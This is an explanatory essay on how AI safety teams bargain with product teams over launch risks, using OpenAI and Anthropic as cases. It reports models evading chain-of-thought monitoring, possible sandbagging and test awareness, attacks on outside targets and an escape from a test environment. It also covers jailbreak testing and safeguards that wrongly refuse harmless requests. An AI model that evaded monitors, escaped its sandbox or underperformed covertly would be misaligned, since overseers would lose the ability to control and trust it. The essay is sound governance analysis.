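# How safety teams at AI companies decide which product risks to contest

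## Safety teams, product teams and the evidence about their disputes

AI companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both product teams and safety teams. A product team builds a product, sets its launch date and is responsible for its use and revenue. A safety team looks for ways the company's models or products could cause harm and tries to reduce that harm. Both teams work for the same executives, and both would usually say that the product should be safe, but they often disagree about how safe it has to be, how much testing is enough and how long customers should wait. Safety staff can slow or change only part of what a company wants to ship, so they have to choose which risks to contest.

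"Safety team" covers several jobs. Companies divide the work differently and often rename the groups, so the names below are common labels rather than any company's organization chart.

| Kind of team | What it works on | What it can delay or change |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | Abuse by users, such as fraud, harassment and child exploitation | Usage rules, account bans, the opening of a feature to more users |
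| Responsible AI | Fairness, privacy and effects on particular groups | Product design, default settings, choice of training data |
| Safety systems | How a model responds to harmful requests once people can use it | What the model refuses, the filters around it, which version ships |
| Catastrophic-risk evaluation | Whether a model could help with, say, a biological weapon or a major cyberattack | The finding that a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards |
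| Alignment research | Whether a model does what its developers and users intend | Training methods, large training runs, use of the model by staff |
| Security | Theft of models, and models that break out of test environments | Access to the model, network connections, work on computing clusters |

Trust and safety staff can do much of their work after a launch, by banning an account or tightening a rule, while alignment and security staff can stop work long before there is a product. OpenAI runs automated monitors over its models during training, and a top-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

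### Friction, ordinary risk and catastrophic risk

Friction is any burden that safety work puts on building or shipping a product, such as delay, computing power, refused requests or staff time. The safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, create friction for security professionals, who often confirm a suspected software flaw by writing a small working attack on it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% with the looser settings reserved for vetted defenders, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Defenders without that special access lose most of this help because the safeguards are meant to keep it from attackers. Two days before the launch, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it expected the safeguards to "create more friction than we ultimately intend".

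Ordinary risk means harm that is fairly frequent, limited in size and correctable. For example, when a chatbot gives a hateful reply, users report it, the company retrains the model or adds a filter, and the next version does better. Catastrophic risk means harm that is rare or unprecedented, very large, and hard or impossible to reverse. One scenario OpenAI used for Astra was a "wormable" exploit against a widely deployed system, an attack that spreads from machine to machine by itself and that a later version of the model could not undo.

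In the podcast interview *The State of AI Safety with Steven Adler* (Frazier and Adler, 2025), Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, makes a related distinction between "brand safety", which keeps a model from offending customers or the government, and work against large-scale harm. Ordinary risk is broader than brand safety. It includes a bad answer to a suicidal user, which can be as grave as any harm for that person, though the company can still learn from the case and correct the model for others.

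### The checks around one launch

A launch review is the set of checks and approvals that a model or feature passes before release. OpenAI described Astra's launch review in two documents, a long system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model) and a seven-point summary, *Safety overview* (2026). Four of the seven points report improvements on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The others concern Astra's hacking ability, new monitoring, and a decline in how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning. OpenAI mostly writes "we" in both documents, so any match between a check and a kind of team is inferred. The checks appear here in order from internal use to public release, though many of the tests probably ran at the same time.

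OpenAI first required Astra to pass alignment tests and then spend a period in restricted use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. Failing the tests blocks internal use. OpenAI also paused some work on Astra in August 2026 until it met stricter security rules. This stage is the earliest chance for alignment and security teams to ask for a change, while a fix can still go into training.

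The content tests dealt mainly with ordinary risks. OpenAI tested Astra on difficult conversations based on real use, and on a separate set for users under 18 that covered subjects such as eating disorders and sexual content. It also measured how often the model refused harmless requests, so the tests covered inconvenience to users as well as harm. A safety systems team could respond to weak results in a category by asking for more training or an extra filter. On requests that combined text and images, Astra did slightly worse than Sol in the hate category, though OpenAI noted that the drop was not statistically significant. A team worried about that category could have asked for a larger test.

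OpenAI then tested Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its rules. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also ran automated searches for new jailbreaks, and one measured portion of these alone used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. The searches found some jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. Because a search like this can always continue, safety staff can ask for another week, and product staff can answer that the last week turned up little.

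To test alignment, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work and counted signs of serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73. Outside testers worked under tighter limits. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction, because the time was short and the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, could not complete its tests of whether monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent. In the institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Alignment testing gave a safety team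 the clearest case of any stage for more time, since a named tester had specific work left to do.

Astra also required the hardest judgement in the review. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what that reasoning revealed. OpenAI wrote that if the model tried to underperform covertly in tests, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". It released Astra anyway because it judged the model more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. An alignment team could have objected that weaker monitoring also weakens the evidence for good behaviour. Supporters of the release could have replied that Astra mostly evaded monitors when testers told it to, and that monitors can catch many highly destructive actions from the actions alone. Both arguments are reasonable, and more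 testing would have helped settle which mattered more.

Companies test models for dangerous capabilities against thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which company policy requires specific safeguards. OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack a widely used web browser and gave it no hints. Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 more to adapt it to the official release. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, which is above "High". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. An evaluation team therefore changes a launch mainly through what it finds. The team can also ask for more effort to draw out a model's abilities, because OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on those abilities.

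The safeguards came next: filters, bans for abusive accounts, restricted access to the most dangerous abilities, tighter security, and a monitor that can pause an agent that seems to be exceeding its instructions. OpenAI modelled the monitor on an internal system, which it estimated uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it watches. The monitor can send alerts but cannot automatically pause the work when requests from outside software reach the model without a lasting record of the conversation, as some do. A safety team could have asked the product team not to make Astra available for such requests until the monitor covered them fully.

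A confidential report on the safeguards then went to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. This was a safety team's last chance to ask for a delay before release, and by then it had to persuade people outside the team.

OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Each step of a staged release gives safety staff another chance to tighten a filter or delay access for a group of users, though reversing a release is harder once customers have the product.

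### Where the evidence comes from

OpenAI published the results of these checks but little about any arguments over them. A safety team could object at each of the stages above, but this does not show that one did. Outsiders depend on company posts, former employees and anonymous accounts in the press to learn about actual disputes.

A company chooses which of its own decisions to describe. It looks best in those that ended in caution, and it has much less reason to announce that its safety team asked for another month and did not get it. For example, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. In late September it dropped the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain,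 explained publicly that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception (Jackson, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026).

Company documents still deserve weight, especially where they include unflattering details. OpenAI gained nothing obvious by publishing that Apollo had three days. Outsiders can also sometimes confirm part of a company's account. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration of its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That supports the existence of the delay, but it doesn't show who inside OpenAI argued for it or whether anyone argued against it.

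Public resignations are biased the other way, towards disputes that safety staff lost, because people who win their disputes, or lose small ones, tend to stay and keep quiet. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several researchers who worked on safeguards publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). He said that OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had employed him, cared more about beating each other and foreign rivals than about safety, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (PBS, 2026). But Coxon had spent his three years at the two companies researching how to train models, so his account is better evidence of what the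 companies put first than of how a safety team bargains over a launch.

Former staff can also explain the pressures on companies without describing a particular dispute. Adler said in Frazier and Adler that companies look for safety measures that work well enough and are "cheap enough that don't compromise our lead". He added that no company would choose its present safety practices if it had no competitors. This may explain why a product team might prevail even when executives share the safety team's worries, though Adler's remarks don't show how often that happens.

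Anonymous accounts offer the most direct evidence of ongoing disputes. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. They described debates over whether to release future models at all, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The number of sources makes the account harder to dismiss, but readers cannot check who they are, whether they sit on safety teams, or how many of their colleagues disagree. People who are alarmed also have more reason to contact a reporter than those who are not.

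All three kinds of evidence miss the disputes that end quietly, which are probably the great majority. For example, if a safety engineer asks for a stricter filter and the product manager agrees the same afternoon, the public sees at most a slightly better score in a system card. If the manager refuses and the engineer drops the matter, the public sees nothing. Known cases can therefore establish that safety teams sometimes stop a release and sometimes fail to, but not how often they win.

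## What a friction budget is and how its costs are counted

A friction budget is the total friction that a safety team can impose before other people in the company overrule, bypass or shrink the team. Suppose a team asks for a week of extra testing before a launch, a stricter filter and a share of the company's processors. It gets all three, then asks for another month. Executives might refuse and launch on the original date. Product managers might start bringing features to review too late for anyone to change them. Or the company might leave the team's next two vacancies open. In each case the team has exceeded its budget, and it probably didn't know the limit beforehand.

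A friction budget is the limit on what a safety team can get others to put up with. The phrase is an analyst's term that no AI company appears to use, and the limit is usually unwritten. The nearest published term is "safety budget", from Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, uses it to mean the extent to which a developer sacrifices usefulness for safety. Unlike a friction budget, this includes precautions that executives would take without anyone asking.

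The idea of a budget helps explain why a company might refuse a sensible request because it came after nine others. But it also suggests that the limit is a number, when it may only be an executive's patience, which can change after a rival's launch or an embarrassing incident.

### Friction for users, the alignment tax and the compliance budget

In writing about AI, "friction" often means something that users feel. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* applies the word to "speed bumps" that a company adds to a workflow on purpose. Renée Richardson Gosline, a researcher at the school, worked with the consultancy Accenture to study employees doing a writing task with a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in AI-generated text. A medium amount of highlighting made them check the text more closely without slowing them much. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) also counts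 unplanned problems as friction, such as a chatbot inventing a fact or a user giving up on a conversation. Users' annoyance counts against a friction budget only when it becomes a problem for the people who build and ship the product. A confirmation box uses little of a safety team's friction budget if nobody complains, but a lot if the product manager thinks it is driving customers away.

Researchers generally use "alignment tax" to mean the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a model behave safely and as intended. A blog post, *The Alignment Tax* (2026), uses the term more narrowly for the burden that safety features place on legitimate users, such as a programmer whose coding assistant refuses to "kill the background process". Each measure or product has its own tax of this kind, and a friction budget limits the total. If engineers make a filter more accurate,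 the tax falls and the safety team can ask for something else without a larger budget.

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham described a similar limit in workplace security in *The Compliance Budget* (2008), for which they interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the costs and benefits they expected from complying, both for themselves and for the company. The researchers concluded that managers should treat employees' willingness to comply like money, because it can limit what security measures achieve. According to a summary of the theory in *Confident yet Concerned* (2026), each new demand uses up some of that willingness, and people who reach their limit refuse to comply or find a way around the rules.

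"The Compliance Budget" argues that employees tolerate only so much inconvenience from security rules before they start evading them, though its seventeen interviews at two companies can't show how large that limit is. Safety reviews at an AI company could produce the same behaviour. An engineer who must wait two days for a review of every small change has a reason to describe the next change as too minor to need one. Every employee has a compliance budget, but the friction budget belongs to the safety team. Most employees can only evade a rule they dislike, but a product leader can ask an executive to abolish it, so a safety team can run out of friction budget even while every engineer obeys.

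### Google's error budget

Google's error budget is a closer comparison, and Google teams write theirs down. It comes from site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Reliability engineers answer for outages, so they have a reason to resist change, while product developers gain from releasing new code quickly. Teams often settle this conflict informally. Google's *Embracing Risk* argues that they usually can't prove the resulting balance is the best one, rather than a result of "the negotiating skills of the engineers involved".

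Under an error budget, product managers first choose a reliability target, such as a service that works 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% is the budget. Over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, that is 43.2 minutes, which Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018) round to 43 in *Understanding error budget overspend*. A monitoring system then counts the failures. If an outage lasts 13 minutes, the developers have about 30 minutes left and can keep releasing new code. If they use up the rest, they stop releasing new code while they make the service more reliable.

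Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018) shows how specific such an agreement can be. If an online game's failures exceed the budget over four weeks, the game gets no further changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs. A single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget leads to a written review. If the parties disagree about the calculation, the chief technology officer decides.

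A friction budget looks much more like the informal balance that Google wanted to replace. It has no agreed target, no neutral system for counting what the safety team has used, and often no document to appeal to. Treynor Sloss (2017) writes in *Tenets of SRE* that Google would ideally spend all of its error budget on the risks of launching things quickly. Product developers therefore spend the error budget, while a safety team spends a friction budget on slowing or changing launches. Launches stop when the error budget runs out, but go ahead when the friction budget does. Google adds that its system depends on reliability engineers having the authority to stop a launch, which many safety teams lack.

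An AI company could use an error budget for some ordinary risks. It could set a maximum rate of hateful replies, measure the rate each week, and stop releasing new features whenever it exceeded the maximum. Catastrophic risks have no comparable weekly rate to measure, and no product manager could reasonably set an allowance for them. Treynor Sloss argues that 100% reliability is the wrong target for almost everything, but he makes an exception for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes.

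Hilton and colleagues also let a company loosen its target if the failures hardly bother its users. Moving from 99.9% to 99.5%, for example, raises the monthly allowance from 43.2 minutes to 216. Loosening the target is reasonable for outages because the people affected are customers, whose behaviour shows how much they mind. Many victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack would never have used the product, so the company could learn little about the harm to them from its sales figures.

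### The budget as a formula

A safety team with a limited budget has to choose the measures that together reduce risk the most without costing more than the budget allows. In symbols, the team has to find

$$\max \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i x_i \le B, \qquad x_i \in \{0,1\}$$

Here *n* is the number of measures the team could ask for, and *i* labels one of them. *xᵢ* equals 1 if the team asks for measure *i* and 0 if it does not. The risk reduction *rᵢ* is how much the measure would lower expected harm, meaning the probability of each harm multiplied by its size. The cost *cᵢ* is the friction the measure creates, and *B* is the friction budget. The sign Σ means "add up over all the measures". Mathematicians call this kind of choice the knapsack problem, after a hiker packing the most valuable load a bag will hold.

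As a shortcut, a team can rank the measures by *rᵢ*/*cᵢ*, the risk reduction per unit of friction, and work down the list until the budget runs out. This works well if every measure is small, but it can fail with large ones. Suppose the team has a budget of ten days and is considering a two-day test that removes 4 units of risk and a ten-day test that removes 15. The short test has the better ratio, but choosing it leaves too little time for the long test, which would have removed almost four times as much risk.

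The formula adds up the risk reductions as if they were independent, but two filters that catch the same attacks remove less risk together than the sum of their separate effects. Costs can also overlap, as when two tests run during the same week. The values of *rᵢ* are estimates that a product team may dispute. *B* is the least certain number, because a team may not know its budget in advance and a badly chosen request may reduce it. The formula is most useful for separating how much a measure is worth from how much of the team's influence it will use up, which people in a dispute easily confuse.

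### When companies trade safety against usefulness

Redwood Research's safety-usefulness tradeoff model uses the same reasoning. It assumes that a developer is willing or able to give up only so much usefulness and picks safety measures by how much safety each one adds for its cost. Anyone who wants more safety can then either invent better or less costly measures, which raises *r* or lowers *c*, or persuade the developer to accept more cost, which raises *B*. Redwood describes two situations in which this makes sense.

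One is the "rushed reasonable developer", a company that shares the safety team's values and view of the risks but is short of time, perhaps because a rival is a year behind and it thinks being caught would be disastrous. Progress on capabilities can increase what such a company devotes to safety, because each advance is worth less to it than the last. Redwood expects this effect to be weaker in practice, since advances spread to rivals through products, hiring, conversation and hacking. A safety team at such a company would mainly want measures that cause less delay. It would have little reason to seek a larger friction budget, because executives who weighed the risks as the team did would already have accepted as much delay as the team thought right.

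The other situation is "limited political will", where the company cares much less about the risks, but people who do care have some influence over it, such as employees who could threaten to quit. The most efficient bargain is for the company to accept changes up to a fixed total cost, *B*, and let the safety staff choose which ones. Safety staff can raise *B* by winning over more of the employees the company would hate to lose. If the executives share their values but doubt the danger, safety staff can also raise *B* by producing evidence, and Redwood notes that executives may even be grateful for this.

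The model fails when a company adopts safety measures to satisfy someone else. A company criticized by employees who have not thought much about the subject will look for the easiest way to calm them. Outside assessors have to focus on points they can justify to their own audience. Legislators have to choose measures in advance, partly by what outsiders can verify, and lobbyists may then change them. Under these conditions, a company can adopt a well-known but weak measure and pass over an easy, effective one. For example, it might spend a month on a regulator's checklist but refuse to spend a day on an obscure test that its own alignment researchers consider more important.

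In that case the safety team has no general budget to spend as it thinks best. Redwood advises people to judge each request by its political feasibility instead. Feasibility depends partly on the cost to the company, but also on how easily others can understand the request, which groups happen to like it, and whether anyone can check that the company complied. A law that capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover would bring back the efficient tradeoff, since the company could meet the cap in the cheapest way. Redwood finds such a law implausible. It expects companies to run risks of around 10% or 20% a year, and thinks that governments that believed this would do something much more drastic than set a cap.

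Redwood thinks outside pressure is plausibly more important than the simple bargain. If so, a friction budget describes everyday disputes between safety and product teams better than it describes a company's response to a new law or a scandal.

### A very small budget

*Ten people on the inside*, an earlier post by the same Redwood researcher, describes what a tiny budget might look like. Ten employees of an AI company are seriously worried that a powerful model could act against its developers' intentions and cause a catastrophe. The company sometimes talks about AI risk but does not take this danger very seriously. Staff can start projects without much permission, so the ten have some freedom, as long as letting them continue is easier for the company than firing them.

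Their measures must use few resources. In the post's scenario, the group has 3% of the company's computing power. The measures must also cause very little trouble for everyone else, because the company will reverse anything that makes other people's work harder. The ten can build systems as complicated as they like, as long as only they have to deal with the complications.

Readers of the post challenged both conditions. One argued that ten people out of roughly 1,000 researchers is 1%, so the group might expect about 1% of the computing power. A defender of the higher figure replied that the group could justify some projects on several grounds, such as monitoring how staff use AI, and so get more than its share by headcount. The sceptic then went lower, to about 0.3%, arguing that safety work usually needs less computing power than building new capabilities and that the company would value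 it less. For an imaginary company that spent $10 billion a year on computing, the guesses run from $30 million to $300 million. This tenfold gap shows how little outsiders can say about the size of a real budget.

The sceptic's main objection was that almost every useful safety measure affects other people's work. Even gathering information for a safety project means interrupting busy colleagues. This seems right for most launch review checks, which make someone wait. The sceptic accepted one partial exception, monitoring that examines the company's own use of AI after the fact, which would still make some workflows harder, but probably not by much. In its later post, Redwood still expects that a few insiders using techniques that place little burden on the company could matter a good deal, but it puts more emphasis than before on pushing companies to accept larger burdens.

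### Delay and computing power

A safety team's requests require several kinds of resources, and plenty of one may not make up for a lack of another. For example, a team with spare processors may still be unable to get two extra days before a launch. Published figures exist for the use of some of these resources, but they measure different things.

Delay is the easiest cost to see. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August. The company wrote that the stricter security rules for its research had brought "great cost and delays". Two weeks is just under 4% of a year. The loss could have been smaller, because smaller-scale training continued, or larger, because a significant number of other research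 jobs were also paused until they met the new rules.

OpenAI accepted these delays after two events. The first came in July, when models it was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The second was the finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level. A safety team asking for the same two weeks in June would probably have met much more resistance, which suggests that a friction budget can grow quickly when executives themselves become alarmed.

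Computing power is easier to measure, but the figures are also easier to misread. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds 20% to the computing used by the monitored work alone, and the amount varies substantially by type of work. If the monitored work made up a quarter of OpenAI's computing, the monitoring would add about 5% to the total. OpenAI has not disclosed the real proportion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A spokesperson said the cost came from internal research and customers would not pay for it. OpenAI therefore has to cover it with money or with processors that research teams would otherwise use.

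OpenAI's best-known promise of computing power to a safety team went badly. In July 2023 the company pledged that, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then would go to superalignment, its programme for controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it was a share of what OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, the pledge would be only 2% of it. One reader of *Ten people on the inside* made the same point, arguing that 3% of a company's computing power today would probably exceed what OpenAI had promised.

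OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when both of its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote when he resigned that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests. The sources may have had grievances, but their account fits Leike's. A safety team's budget is what it can actually use, and a public pledge is weak evidence of that unless someone reports what the team received.

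### Wrongly refused requests

When a safeguard blocks a harmless request, the user doesn't get an answer and may stop using the product. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on these refusals for its classifiers, which are automated filters that check conversations for dangerous content. The first version added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The next version, which Anthropic described in January 2026, added about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless queries. That is about 500 refusals per million harmless queries, compared with the roughly 3,800 that the first version added.

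Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on the newer version, that the original costs "limited the deployment viability" of the system. This is direct evidence from inside a company that friction affects which safeguards it can use. They first developed a more robust filter that cost about 50% more to run than the original, then cut the cost of that design more than fortyfold. A safety team that can do this gains far more room for safeguards than it would by winning an argument over a few per cent of the company's processors.

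An average can hide a heavy burden on a small group of users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a broad academic test, but 26% of those from a much harder test for specialists. A product manager who sells to chemical companies would have good reason to fight such a filter, even though one whose customers are mostly office workers might barely notice it.

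Friction rose again with the newest models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that pass certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and the copying of models to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said it had set them conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". This means it accepted more wrongly blocked requests to avoid a longer delay.

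The 5% isn't comparable to the earlier 0.05% because it counts whole sessions, each of which may contain many requests, and includes cases in which the safeguards worked as intended. The burden was again uneven. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards sent every task in ProgramBench, a programming test, to the weaker model. Several independent organisations also reported that they could not fully evaluate Fable 5.

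Anthropic then changed the safeguards more than once. Montti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that the company withdrew Fable 5 for a time and brought it back by 1 July with a new classifier that could produce more false alarms. In August it adjusted the biology safeguards to send 85% fewer biology exchanges to the weaker model, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026). Fable 5 still restricted professional biology research and drug development. A later model, Claude Opus 5, handed over suspected hacking requests less often than Fable 5 did, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. This pattern suggests that a company will tolerate a high rate of wrong refusals more readily for a few weeks around a launch than indefinitely.

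### Staff time and goodwill

Safety work takes time from the safety team and from everyone who has to answer its questions or change their plans. Companies rarely publish figures for this. Anthropic reported that people spent more than 1,700 hours attacking its newer classifiers to find weaknesses. That is about ten months of full-time work for one person, not counting the time of the engineers who built the system and fixed what the attackers found. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff had to review paused research jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume, and each decision took time from people who would otherwise have been doing research.

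Google has a written rule that its reliability engineers may spend at most half their hours on day-to-day operations, according to Treynor Sloss. When a product creates more work than that, managers send the excess back to the product's developers until the load falls. An AI company could apply the same rule to safety reviews, so that a product team whose features kept causing problems would have to supply its own staff to deal with them. This would give the product team more reason to fix problems early and reduce the safety team's need to ration its attention.

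Goodwill is colleagues' willingness to cooperate when they could argue, delay or go to an executive. Nobody publishes a measure of it, but it affects how much effort every other request takes. A product manager who trusts a safety engineer may agree to a two-day delay after a short conversation, while one who has sat through several false alarms may first demand evidence that takes a week to gather. The loss of goodwill can also outlast any single launch. In the discussion of *Ten people on the inside*, one reader worried that a company might conclude that people concerned about misaligned AI "constantly cause problems for us" and stop hiring them.

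Safety staff can also earn goodwill back. Another reader suggested choosing safety measures that make the main product more useful, for example by catching failures that the product team would want to fix anyway. The sceptic who thought 3% of the computing power was too generous similarly suggested that the ten could combine monitoring of the company's own AI use with analyses that even a careless developer would find useful.

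## Who decides under company policies and the law

A safety team can have three kinds of power over a launch. It may advise someone who is free to ignore it. It may have a veto, in which case the launch cannot go ahead without its agreement. It may also be able to invoke a rule the company has already adopted that binds everyone, including executives.

Suppose a team wants two more weeks to improve a filter against questions about biological weapons. A team that can only advise has to convince an executive that the filter is worth the delay, and the request uses up some of its friction budget. A team with a veto can block the launch, but the product team will complain about the lost revenue, and the executives who granted the veto can take it back. If company policy already forbids releasing any model that could help a novice make such a weapon until the filter passes a set test, the product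 manager can still dispute whether the model is that capable. But nobody has to decide whether the filter is worth two weeks, because the company decided that before it knew which launch the policy would delay.

Executives who write a policy in advance are not yet under pressure from a launch date or a rival's announcement, so they may agree to safety measures that they would resist later. If they publish the policy, breaking it could also embarrass them. A measure that the policy requires no longer competes with the safety team's other requests, and the friction it causes does not count against *B* in the friction budget formula.

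People can still argue about whether a model has crossed the threshold, whether the safeguards are good enough and whether the company should change the rule. A rule therefore protects a safety team best when the people who settle those questions have no stake in the launch.

### OpenAI's advisory group

Under OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, staff first run automated tests on a model and report the results. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and either determines whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper research, such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the ways severe harm could still happen and how well each safeguard works. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone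 the chief executive names, makes the final decision.

Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Leadership can decide without the group, which has no veto and "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

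The group has some control over which questions leadership must answer. It approves the harm scenarios behind the thresholds, decides whether the policy covers a model when that is unclear, and can ask for deeper tests when a model seems close to the Critical level. Once the group finds that a model has crossed a threshold, the company must have safeguards, although leadership judges whether they are sufficient. OpenAI also makes it part of the group's written job to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks.

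The rules cover only a narrow set of harms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. To qualify for a threshold, a risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Hateful replies and privacy leaks don't meet these criteria, so the teams that work on them have to bargain. The 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the policy, and *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Staff worried about election propaganda could no longer point to a threshold and had to negotiate too.

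A year later OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for regulators. It covers smaller disasters, in which a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and it includes harmful manipulation. But OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and prefers to rely on monitoring after release, so staff still have no measurable threshold to point to. OpenAI refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides on a release. OpenAI (2026) called that framework "the foundation" of its approach when it announced the new document on 28 May.

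### Anthropic before and after February 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. A safety team relying on that promise only had to show that the safeguards were not ready, without also having to show that a pause would make the world safer on balance.

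Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry measures are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If one careful company paused while others continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, it also argued that governments now put competitiveness ahead of safety.

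Critics replied that a company should keep a promise even when doing so hurts its business. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that many now expected it to do nothing for safety that would much interfere with its business plans. One reader, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on what rivals did. If the company had meant the policy to depend on rivals, the reader argued, it could have written that down from the start.

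Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would do little good, but its critics may still be right about the promise. Safety staff most need a rule when the company has a lot to lose by following it, which is also when the company has the most reason to conclude that following it alone would be pointless.

Version 3 replaced the promise with procedures. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and report on its progress, though it does not treat the goals as firm commitments. In-house experts draft each Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They send their decision to the board and to the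 Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

The officer also approves relevant training and release decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, monitors whether safety work has enough resources, and interprets unclear parts of the policy. Because a Risk Report needs approval from both the officer and the chief executive, the officer appears to have a veto. Anthropic does not explain in the policy who appoints or dismisses the officer, or what happens if the two disagree, so the strength of that veto is hard to judge.

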